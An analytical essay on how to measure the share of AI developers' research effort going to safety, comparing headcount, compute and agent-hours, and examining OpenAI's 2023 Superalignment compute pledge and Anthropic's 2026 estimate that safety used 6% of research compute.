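# Units for measuring the safety share of automated AI research labor

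## What a safety share measures and why headcount no longer works

The safety share of an AI developer is the fraction of its research and development that goes toward making AI systems safe:

safety share = safety work ÷ all AI research and development work

The safety share is safety work divided by all AI research and development work, with both measured in the same unit. Safety work includes testing models for dangerous behavior, finding out why they misbehave, and building tools to monitor and control them. Most of the rest is capabilities research, which makes models able to do more. The total excludes the work of serving customers, so a developer's share does not fall just because its chatbot becomes popular. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated that safety accounted for about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July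 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

A safety share measures how a developer divides its research effort between safety and capabilities. It doesn't measure whether the safety effort is large enough or any good, and 5% of a huge program can produce more safety research than half of a small one. The division matters because AI systems now do part of the research, and they may not help safety and capabilities equally. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure. If so, safety could fall behind at a company that never decided to neglect it. Tracking the safety share is one way to notice this, provided the share measures what it appears to measure.

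### Counting people

Headcount used to be the obvious unit for safety share, and it was a reasonable one because people did the research. A developer with 1,000 researchers, 50 of them working on safety, had a safety share of 5%. Some researchers accomplish as much as several others, but much of that difference averages out across a few dozen people, and working days are about as long on one team as on another. Inflating the number was expensive because each person added to the safety team cost a salary. Outsiders could also check it roughly. Chan and colleagues note that personnel departments already hold the records and that sites such as LinkedIn show some of the same information.

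Commentators still use headcount to measure safety effort. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson concludes from a rough estimate of the companies' staffing that investment in safety roles looks negligible next to spending on more powerful systems. Inferring effort from staffing is sound only while people do the work.

Increasingly, researchers direct this work instead of doing it themselves. They direct agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor. Agents have become good at research chores very quickly. In 2024, AI systems given the code and data behind a published paper could reproduce its results roughly 20% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that fifteen months later they were scoring near the test's maximum. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August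 2026 the company's research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work.

The developer described earlier has 50 safety researchers out of 1,000. If each safety researcher directs two agents and everyone else directs eight, safety has 100 of 7,700 agents, or 1.3%. If the safety researchers direct eight each and everyone else directs two, safety has 400 of 2,300, or 17%. The headcount share is 5% in both cases, so it no longer measures how much of the research labor goes to safety.

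Headcount is also an unreliable sign that agents have taken over research work, because it may not fall when they do. Chan and colleagues explain that, until automation is complete, AI tools can make each human researcher more valuable. A company may therefore keep its staff or even add to it as long as some step, such as choosing the direction of research, still needs people. The numbers of safety staff and total staff could both hold steady while most of the work moved to agents.

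### What to count instead

Compute, or computing power, is the candidate unit with the most support. It is usually measured in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Training compute is used to create or update a model, whether in a small experiment or a final training run. Inference compute is used to run a finished model, including every agent doing research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for slowing AI development, would have companies log every job in hours on GPUs, the most common AI chips. Companies would then convert hours on different chips to a common measure, such as hours on Nvidia's H100.

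An agent-hour is one hour of running time by one agent, and eight of them make an agent-workday. This is the closest unit to headcount, with an agent in place of an employee. Parallel instances are copies of a model or agent running at the same time, so a count of them applies to a single moment, like a count of the people in an office at noon. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers bill for the use of their models by the token.

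Compute, hours, instances and tokens are inputs to research, and a developer's machines can log them more or less automatically. Outputs are the results, such as a finding, a new method or a test that catches something. Simply counting results is flawed because it gives each one the same weight. Finke concedes this in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, which estimates safety shares from the publications of three developers. Quality-weighted output tries to fix this by multiplying each result by a rating of its worth before adding the results up.

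People care about outputs, but measuring outputs instead of inputs requires someone to rate them. OpenAI describes the same difficulty in its own measurements, saying that the amount of code its teams write is easy to gather but hard to interpret, while metrics closer to research progress are complex to build and validate.

### How a share can rise without more safety research

Inflation here means a rise in the reported safety share without a matching rise in safety research. There are two main ways to produce it.

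Padding means using more units for the same safety work. For example, an agent might take two hours on a job it could finish in one, reread the same files ten times, or run on more chips than it needs. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as when a safety team with a generous budget stops economizing. Some of the extra use may be worthwhile, since running an experiment three times gives a more trustworthy result than running it once, and it can be hard to tell thoroughness from padding.

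Using a fraction offers some protection against padding, because padding that is uniform across the company cancels out. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units in all, 50 of them on safety, for a share of 5%. If every agent at the company doubles its use without getting more done, safety has 100 units of 2,000, and the share is still 5%. This is a good reason to prefer a share to a raw total. A company that announces it has doubled its safety agent-hours, without giving a denominator, may only have switched to wordier agents everywhere.

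If only the safety agents double their use, nothing cancels. Safety now has 100 units of 1,050, and the share goes from 5% to 9.5% with no more research done. In general, if the starting share is *s* and safety agents use *k* times as many units for the same work, the reported share becomes

*ks* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*s*).

When *s* is small, this is close to *k* times *s*, so padding raises a developer's low share almost in proportion. Going from 5% to 20% takes a factor of 4.75. That much waste would be absurd for a team of people, but it is less absurd for software that anyone can set to recheck its work.

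Relabelling means classing existing work as safety work, which raises the safety share without changing the total. If the same developer reclassifies 50 units of other work, it reports 100 of 1,000, or 10%. To report 20%, it has to reclassify 150 units, about a sixth of its other work. Unlike padding, relabelling doesn't increase the total, so an auditor can catch it only by examining the projects themselves. Choosing a better unit does little to help, because a mislabelled project is mislabelled whether it is measured in chip-hours, agent-hours or tokens.

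Much research could be relabeled as safety work because it makes a model both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary too fuzzy for any classification to capture what really improves capabilities. They want a definition that holds up even when companies "adjust or reframe their activities" to get around it, and they would rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss capabilities work. Dean and Larsen add that misclassification can happen without explicit deception. A manager who knows that the safety number should go up will sincerely judge quite a few projects to be relevant to safety.

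Their made-up example of a company's compute shows how much the safety share can depend on how one category is classified. Capabilities research takes 64% of the company's compute, other research takes 4%, and the classifiers that monitor customers' traffic for misuse take another 4%. If the "other research" is all safety work and the classifiers count as part of serving customers, the safety share is 4 out of 68, or about 6%. If the classifiers count as safety research instead, the share is 8 out of 72, or about 11%. Running the classifiers makes the product safer, but it isn't research.

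A share can also rise because the rest of the company's research shrinks. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the blog version of the same proposal, compares the first allocation with a second, in which capabilities research falls to 19% of the company's compute and safety research rises to 11%. The safety share of research compute rises about sixfold, from about 6% to 37%, while safety's share of the company's total compute less than triples. Strictly by the definition, the excess is inflation, although nobody has padded or relabelled anything, and people who want capabilities research to slow down would call it success. This is a reason to ask for the two quantities that make up the ratio as well as the ratio itself.

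People disagree about what counts as safety work, and that dispute would overwhelm any comparison of units. To compare the units fairly, we hold the definition fixed and vary only what is counted. We return to the definition where a particular case depends on it.

### Four questions for every unit

Once the definition is fixed, a unit's suitability for public reporting depends on how hard it is to inflate, whether it stays comparable when the model changes, whether an outsider can check it, and how closely it tracks the research done.

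Padding the safety share of compute is expensive if it takes chips away from useful work, but cheap if the chips would otherwise sit idle. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so wasting even 1% of that would cost around $100 million a quarter. But in Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of the company's compute is idle, with part of that in reserve or out of service. If the company ran pointless safety jobs on half of its idle compute, the safety share would rise from about 6% to about 10%, for little more than the cost of the electricity. Parallel instances are even cheaper to pad, since a copy waiting for instructions can count the same as one that is working.

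Switching models can change the safety share unintentionally. If a new model finishes the same tasks in half the time and all teams switch together, agent-hours halve on both sides and the share stays the same. If only the capabilities teams switch, their 950 units become 475, and safety's unchanged 50 units are now 9.5% of the total. Padding produced the same figure, because the share depends only on the ratio between the two sides. Compute has a milder version of this weakness. Chan and colleagues warn that a breakthrough in efficiency can reduce the compute an activity needs. New chips also do more per hour than old ones, so a count of chip-hours needs conversion ratios.

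Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes an Anthropic post that calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. Chips, unlike agent-hours, are physical objects in buildings. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives the auditor two tasks: confirming that the visible compute is doing what the company claims, and confirming that there is no hidden compute elsewhere. The fact that chips are physical helps mostly with one of these. Hidden capabilities work would be missing from the denominator, which would raise the reported safety share. For now, most of the numbers come from the companies themselves, and Chan and colleagues expect them to be hard to verify. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development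 inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed independent evaluators, with access to internal data, to monitor such metrics.

The hardest thing to establish is how closely a unit tracks research, because research needs several inputs at once. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it simply: researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, and compute without researchers has nothing worth running. He uses a model, due to Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in AI software is proportional to

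(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

where the labor can be human or AI. The model describes software progress in general, so applying it to a safety team is a stretch, but the arithmetic is instructive. Give the team twice the agent labor and no more compute for experiments, and its output rises by 46%. Double the compute and leave the labor alone, and output rises by 37%. Only doubling both doubles the research. So even if every new agent-hour is honest, and no one pads or relabels anything, a count of safety agent-hours can report 100% growth where the research grew by less than half.

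## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a new team to research how to control future AI systems. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort." The pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by that July. Many people understood it as a promise of a fifth of OpenAI's compute, without that limit, and those who repeated it often left out the words "to date."

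The new team was called Superalignment. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to work out how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and then run it on vast amounts of compute, which is why the pledge was for compute rather than headcount. The preparation also needed a lot of chips, because it included deliberately training misaligned models to test whether the team's methods caught them.

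Headcount would have been misleading here because a good part of the new team was existing OpenAI safety staff. Leike said that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Further down the same announcement, OpenAI promised the compute to a problem rather than to the new team. It was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. OpenAI considered the team its main bet but expected many teams to contribute. Leike also moved between the two versions. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, he said the 20% was for "this effort" and then rephrased that as the effort of alignment.

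The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* used the simplest version, describing the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute." The South China Morning Post kept the four years but dropped "to date," so a reader could think the pledge covered 20% of the chips OpenAI would acquire over those four years, which would make the promise many times larger.

### The refused requests and the end of the team

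The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute.

Most of the public detail comes from *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a *Fortune* article based on half a dozen anonymous sources. They said that OpenAI set its compute budgets every quarter and that the team's budget never came close to 20%. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute to start new projects, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.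 The team still published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of chips blocked its more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If that's right, the board fight can't be the whole explanation. The team had to argue for its chips each quarter like everyone else, and the sources said only Sutskever had enough standing in the company to win those arguments. This suggests that nobody had written the 20% into a budget.

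This is good evidence that the team received far less than 20%. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer his request for comment, but Leike complained under his own name. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, testified to the Senate that September that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (Saunders, 2024). "Resources" may cover more than chips, and nobody has published the log of chip-hours that would show how far the team's share fell below 20%.

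### A fixed amount or a share of a growing total

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure might have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for the first three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

These readings differ partly because "compute" in OpenAI's sentence can mean either capacity, measured in chips, or use, measured in chip-hours. A company that sets aside a fifth of its chips for four years gives up a fifth of its original capacity each year. If it instead promises a fifth of one year's chip-hours and spreads them over four years, it gives up only 5% of that capacity each year.

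The gap widens once the company grows. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of capacity at the time of the pledge and its capacity tripled every year, a rate invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Each unit runs for a full year, so the company uses 4,000 units over the four years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's capacity | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 | 100% |
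| A fifth of the original capacity, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| A fifth of one year's use, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| A fifth of one year's use, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |
| A fifth of each year's capacity | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |

Reading the pledge as a fifth of each year's capacity implies forty times as much compute as reading it as a fifth of one year's use, yet "the 20% pledge" fairly describes both. The words "to date" rule out the largest version and leave a fixed amount, which shrinks quickly as a share of a growing company's compute. Even 20 units every year, a full fifth of capacity in the first year, is less than 1% of capacity in the fourth.

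The pledge also becomes easier to keep the longer OpenAI waits, as its total compute grows. Seventeen units would be 17% of the company's compute in the first year but 0.6% in the fourth. If OpenAI waited until then, the safety team would have spent three years with almost no compute for its experiments. Since OpenAI gave no schedule, it could refuse every request in the first year and still say that it meant to deliver later.

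Tripling is close to the actual yearly growth in OpenAI's compute when measured by electrical power. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), by the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gives 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so computing power grew faster than that. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts the disclosed power into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. It estimates about 100,000 at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold growth each year. With fourfold growth in the example, 20 units a year come to 0.9% of the four-year total instead of 2%.

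If OpenAI's capacity in July 2023 was about what it had at the end of that year, these estimates put a fifth of it at roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.04 gigawatts. By the end of 2025, that was 1.2% of the company's computing power but 2.1% of its electrical power, so the pledge looks almost twice as large in watts as in H100-equivalents. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could do in about 17 days the computing that 20,000 H100-equivalents would do in four years.

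Part of that fleet serves customers, which a safety share excludes from the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts the 2025 split at roughly half for research and development and half for serving users, with more going to research the year before. 20,000 H100-equivalents are about 2.4% of the research half. OpenAI's announcement promised a fifth of all secured compute, without separating research from serving users, so the pledge would have started out at well above 20% of research compute.

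"Secured" is also ambiguous. OpenAI mostly rents its chips from cloud companies, so the word can't mean "owned." Friar writes that securing compute takes commitments made years in advance, so the compute secured by July 2023 could include chips that had not yet arrived. In the example, suppose existing contracts already covered the second year's 300 units. A fifth of secured capacity is then 20 units in the first year and 60 in each of the other three, which adds up to 200 units, or 5% of the total instead of 2%. Outsiders would need to see the contracts to know which base applies.

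A company has a reasonable case for promising a fixed amount of compute rather than a percentage. For a team of 25, 20,000 H100-equivalents would be 800 per person. A fifth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would be 13,600 per person, which a team that small might struggle to use well. Insisting on the percentage would encourage padding. But the Superalignment team was asking for more chips and not getting them, so this argument can't excuse the refusals. Its leaders also planned to scale up with automated researchers, so the number of people on the team would not have limited how much compute it could use.

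### One team or the whole company

On July 22, 2024, five U.S. senators wrote to Altman and asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating. The senators cited the original announcement, but their question left out "secured to date", which made the commitment larger. It also replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general, which made the commitment easier to meet.

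Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied for the company. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, OpenAI said it would continue to uphold the promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon added in his letter that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman posted the same message on August 1. His post, reproduced by NDTV, wrote of "at least 20% of the computing resources" for "safety efforts across the entire company," and he also left out "secured to date."

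OpenAI has a point about the team, since the original announcement said that many teams would contribute. A shortfall on one of them therefore doesn't prove that the company broke its word. The reply is much weaker on what the compute was for. In 2023 OpenAI promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, and it described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make current models safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation and bias. The reply's phrase "safety efforts across the entire company" also covers those existing efforts.

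OpenAI could also appear to meet the pledge by relabelling existing work. Suppose that the Superalignment team used 2 of the 100 units and that existing safety work on current products used 18 (both figures are invented). If only the team's compute counts, OpenAI delivered a tenth of what it promised. If safety work across the whole company counts, it delivered exactly 20% without starting any new projects. When OpenAI disbanded the team, it said it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm, according to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. That may have been good for their work, but it made the narrower count even harder because there was no longer a team whose compute anyone could look up.

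Whether OpenAI broke the pledge depends on how the pledge is read. If the compute was for the Superalignment team, OpenAI had failed by May 2024, because the team no longer existed. If it was for safety work across the company at any time in the four years, the deadline is July 2027 and outsiders have no way to check. The senators asked for the percentage only if OpenAI's answer to their main question was no. OpenAI answered yes and gave no figure for the compute it was actually using for safety.

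OpenAI's later statements on alignment are no more specific. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces a $7.5 million grant to outside researchers, says the company invests "heavily" in alignment and safety research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says it is investing "aggressively." Neither post gives a share of compute or mentions the 2023 pledge. Anthropic's 2026 estimate that safety used 6% of research compute is lower than the 20% OpenAI pledged, but it measures actual use.

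In its August 2026 post, OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models for dangerous behavior takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. OpenAI hasn't said that it counts this toward the pledge, but "safety efforts across the entire company" would seem to include it. Monitoring 100,000 H100-equivalents of inference, about 6% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, would take another 20,000, a fifth of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2023. If the pledge covers only chips that were already running then, OpenAI could meet it by monitoring its own models, without any additional research on aligning a superintelligence.

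## Anthropic's 2026 estimate that safety used 6% of research compute

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published a post on measuring the pace of AI development that included an estimate of how it divides its compute. According to EconoTimes, safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20. This estimate covers compute Anthropic had already used, whereas OpenAI promised a percentage of its compute to safety in 2023 and never published what it delivered.

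Days before the post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley treats the new metrics as part of working out that plan. Anthropic wrote that it would expect the numbers to change if developers coordinated, so the 6% is a baseline from before any agreement.

Measured in dollars, 6% is a large amount. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $770 million a week. If half of the 2026 spending went to research, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025, safety's 6% cost about $23 million a week, or $1.2 billion a year. That is almost three times what Anthropic spent on compute for all purposes in 2023.

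### What Anthropic counted as safety

Anthropic called the estimate conservative, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. The company did not count work that improves both a model's abilities and its safety, or the compute that runs its safety classifiers.

The safety share could depend heavily on how dual-purpose work is counted. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a tenth of the other 94% of research compute went to such work. Under Anthropic's rule, the safety share is 6%. If the company counted all the dual-purpose work as safety, the share would be 15.4%. If it excluded that work from both the safety figure and the total, the share would be 6.6%.

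Anthropic's rule gives some protection against relabelling, because a project with any benefit to capabilities doesn't count as safety. Dean and Larsen likewise count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield point out that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Nobody could evade that definition, but it would make every developer's safety share zero.

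A strict rule also excludes safety work that a developer builds into the training of its main models, because the same training makes the models more useful. A company that wanted to report a higher safety share would then have a reason to move compute from that work to separate safety projects, even if the built-in work did more good.

Leaving out the classifiers is easier to defend, because running them isn't research. The same argument applies to monitoring a company's own agents. IT之家 reports that an Anthropic system checks agents' actions before they take effect, and that it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Such a system needs more compute as the number of agents grows, whatever they are working on. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about a fifth as much compute as the inference it covers. At that rate, a developer that used 60 of its 1,000 units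 of compute for safety and then gave its capabilities agents another 100 units would need 20 more for monitoring. Counting those 20 as safety research would raise its safety share from 6% to 7.1%, although it had only expanded capabilities research.

According to IT之家, Anthropic describes its metrics as prototypes and says comparing developers would require a common method and independent checks. OpenAI has not published a comparable measurement of the compute it uses for safety, so outsiders can't say whether 6% is high or low for the industry.

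### Two versions of the 12% figure

Anthropic published another compute figure for the same week, about 12%, and news reports disagree about what it measures. According to EconoTimes, AI-driven research and development made up about 12% of Anthropic's research compute. According to IT之家, 12% was safety's share of the compute for AI-driven work. Сизов (2026) wrote in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* that 6% to 12% of the company's compute went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. "Monitoring" is probably a mistake, since Anthropic left its classifiers out of the estimate, but like IT之家, he treats both figures as measures of safety compute.

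EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents. This makes the EconoTimes version plausible, because anyone setting such a limit would want to know the agents' current share. However, two reports from the days right after the post support the other version, so it remains unclear which is correct.

If the correct version is that AI-driven work took 12% of research compute, that figure can overlap with safety's 6%, because compute used by an agent doing safety research counts toward both. The overlap could be anywhere from zero to six percentage points, so safety's share of AI-driven compute could be anywhere from zero to half. The two figures therefore wouldn't show whether agents were helping safety as much as capabilities.

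If 12% was instead safety's share of AI-driven compute, that was twice its share of research compute overall. AI-driven work could then have used at most about half of research compute, since 12% of anything larger would exceed the 6% that safety used in total. The higher share wouldn't prove that Anthropic had favored safety when allocating agents, because large training runs could produce the same gap by adding to total compute without adding any agents.

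### Agents as labor, experiments as equipment

Inference by research agents resembles labor, because the agents use it to read papers, write code, decide what to try next and interpret the results. Compute for experiments is more like laboratory equipment, because it trains and tests the small models that show whether an idea works. A final training run is closer to manufacturing, because it turns finished research into a product.

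A hypothetical developer uses 1,000 units of research compute in a week. The total for agents is based on the EconoTimes version of the 12% figure, and the total for safety is based on Anthropic's 6% estimate. The rest of the split is invented.

| | All work | Safety work | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| Experiments | 480 | 40 | 8% |
| Agents | 120 | 20 | 17% |
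| Everything | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| Everything except the final run | 600 | 60 | 10% |

The developer could truthfully report 6%, 10% or 17%. The 17% is the best replacement for headcount, since agents do the work that employees used to do. The 8% measures how well equipped the safety researchers are. The 6% covers everything the company spends on making new models, including a training run that needs little further research once started.

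There is a good case for leaving out the final run, because it can be very large and its size is weak evidence of how the company divides its research effort. But if developers could leave it out, they would have a reason to count other work as part of it. If this developer moved 100 units of capabilities experiments into its "final run," the remaining total would fall to 500 and the safety share would rise from 10% to 12%. Publishing the whole table would remove most of that incentive, because readers would see the final run grow by the same 100 units.

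The choice of denominator also affects how much padding can inflate safety's share. If the safety agents use 40 units for work that previously took 20, safety's share of agent inference rises from 17% to 29%, while its share of all research compute rises only from 6% to 8%. The broader figure is harder to inflate because agents are a small part of it, but for the same reason it would barely change if safety labor really doubled.

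Separating inference from training does not fully separate labor from equipment. Dean and Larsen's category of internal inference includes coding agents, tests of models, and the practice attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. Those attempts are technically inference, but they serve a training run. If they made up half of the final run in the example, total inference would be 320 units instead of 120, and safety's 20 units would be about 6% of inference instead of 17%. A developer that reports a "safety share of inference" therefore has to specify which kinds of inference it counts.

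"AI-driven" is similarly ambiguous. It could cover only the compute that runs the agents, or also the compute used by the experiments they start. If agents started half of the experiments in the example, the narrow count would be 12% of research compute and the broad count 36%. Dean and Larsen's proposed log would allow both counts, because it would record which agent started each research job.

Some agent labor may not appear in a developer's compute. Lifland notes that a company could use other companies' publicly available models for its own AI research, in which case the inference would run in someone else's data center. If the capabilities teams in the example moved 60 of their 100 agent units to an outside supplier, safety's share of the developer's own agent inference would double to 33% with no change in anyone's research.

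### Whether compute can replace labor

Adding labor and equipment together makes sense if one can easily replace the other, but the total can be misleading if they are complements, meaning each needs the other to be useful.

According to Tadepalli, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI itself caused 80% of the acceleration. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had access to the company's internal data. Tadepalli thinks AI caused less than half of the acceleration, because a company whose agents make its researchers more productive also has a strong incentive to buy more research compute.

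The incentive follows from the formula he borrows from Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so the value of one more unit of compute is proportional to (labor ÷ compute)^0.55. If agents double the research labor, an extra unit of compute becomes 46% more valuable, and its value returns to the old level only once compute has also doubled. Some of the acceleration that METR credits to AI would then come from the additional chips.

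Outsiders can't settle the disagreement from the published evidence. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Tadepalli's correction depends on a model of how labor and compute combine, although he says his main result doesn't depend on the model's particular equation.

Greenblatt's formula assumes a middling degree of substitution. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how readily one input can take the place of another. When σ is 0, research needs labor and compute in fixed proportions, as a delivery company needs one driver per van. When σ is infinite, the two are interchangeable. Greenblatt's formula has a σ of 1. The standard general version is

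progress = (0.55 × labor^r + 0.45 × compute^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ.

The table shows how progress changes when one input grows from one unit to ten and the other stays at one. The calculation uses Greenblatt's values of 0.55 and 0.45 throughout.

| σ | Ten times the labor | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Infinite | 6.0 | 5.1 |

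With a σ of 0.5, even unlimited labor couldn't raise progress above 2.2 times its starting level. A safety team in that position could still lack the chips to test its ideas, no matter how many agents it ran.

Anthropic's experience suggests that at least some inputs are hard to replace. The news site The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at the company. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which holds that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up most of the time. But the scarce input here is human attention, so the example is little help in judging whether agents can make up for a shortage of chips.

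The Decoder also describes Anthropic's scenario in which AI systems fully take over their own improvement and only compute limits the pace. All research labor would then be inference, so a developer's compute would cover both labor and equipment. This favors compute as a unit, because it captures more of the research effort as agents replace people. But compute still doesn't show whether a safety team has the right mix of labor and equipment.

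If the developer moves another 60 units of compute from capabilities research to the safety team with 20 units for agents and 40 for experiments, the safety share doubles to 12%, however the team uses the new compute. If agents supply all of the team's labor and Greenblatt's formula applies, putting all the new compute into experiments raises the team's output by 51%. Doubling both inputs raises it by 100%, and putting all the new compute into agents raises it by 114%, because the team was short of labor. If the work instead needs exactly two units of experiments for each unit of agents, adding only one of the inputs doesn't increase the team's output at all, even though the safety share has doubled without any padding or relabelling.

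### How much compute safety research needs

IT之家 reports that Anthropic also cautioned, reasonably, that a share of compute doesn't represent its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model.

Suppose that capabilities research follows Greenblatt's formula, while safety research relies more on labor, with exponents of 0.8 for labor and 0.2 for compute. A team makes the best use of its compute by dividing it between agents and experiments in proportion to those exponents. If each side uses 100 units of compute for agents, capabilities research will need about 82 units for experiments and safety research only 25. Safety then has half of the agent labor but 41% of the compute for agents and experiments. If a final training run of 200 units is counted toward capabilities, safety's share of all compute falls to 25%. Measured by compute,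 a company that divided its research labor equally would appear to put three times as much into capabilities as into safety.

This makes 6% of compute consistent with a larger share of research labor, though it doesn't show that safety's share of labor at Anthropic was larger. A team's need for compute also depends on which projects it chooses, and a team with few chips will choose projects that don't need many. Kahn's sources said a shortage of chips blocked the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas. If other safety teams work under similar limits, the low compute needs of safety research are partly a result of low compute budgets and can't fully justify them.

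Westover and Sheffield propose treating activities that use very little compute as negligible. This is sensible for their purpose of slowing capabilities research by restricting its compute. It works less well for measuring the safety share, because a team could find a serious flaw in a model by reading its outputs closely, using almost no compute.

### One large run or one unusual week

Anthropic's estimate covers a single week, and a large training run can last much longer. In the 1,000-unit example, whether the safety share changes when the final run ends depends on where its 400 units go. If they go to capabilities experiments, the share stays at 6%. If they go to serving customers, research compute falls to 600 units and the share rises to 10%, even though the safety team's work has not changed.

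Suppose that final runs occupy 20 weeks of the year and that customers use those chips in the other 32. Over the year, safety uses 3,120 of 39,200 units, or 8%. A developer that publishes a figure for a single week could report either 6% or 10%, depending on the week. Averaging the weekly percentages gives 8.5%, because it gives weeks with fewer total units the same weight as weeks with more. Adding up the units before calculating the percentage avoids the problem.

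A burst of safety work has a similar effect on a short window. If the team runs one big experiment during a final-run week and uses 120 units instead of 60, the share for that week is 11%, but the share for the year rises only from 8.0% to 8.1%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic picked its July week to get a flattering result, but a company that chooses its week afterward could do so. To prevent this, Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks that covers the whole period.

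Regular disclosures would also show whether safety compute was keeping up with the company's growth. An estimate by You puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at about fourfold a year. If research compute grew at that rate and safety compute only doubled, safety's share would fall from 6% to 3% within a year.

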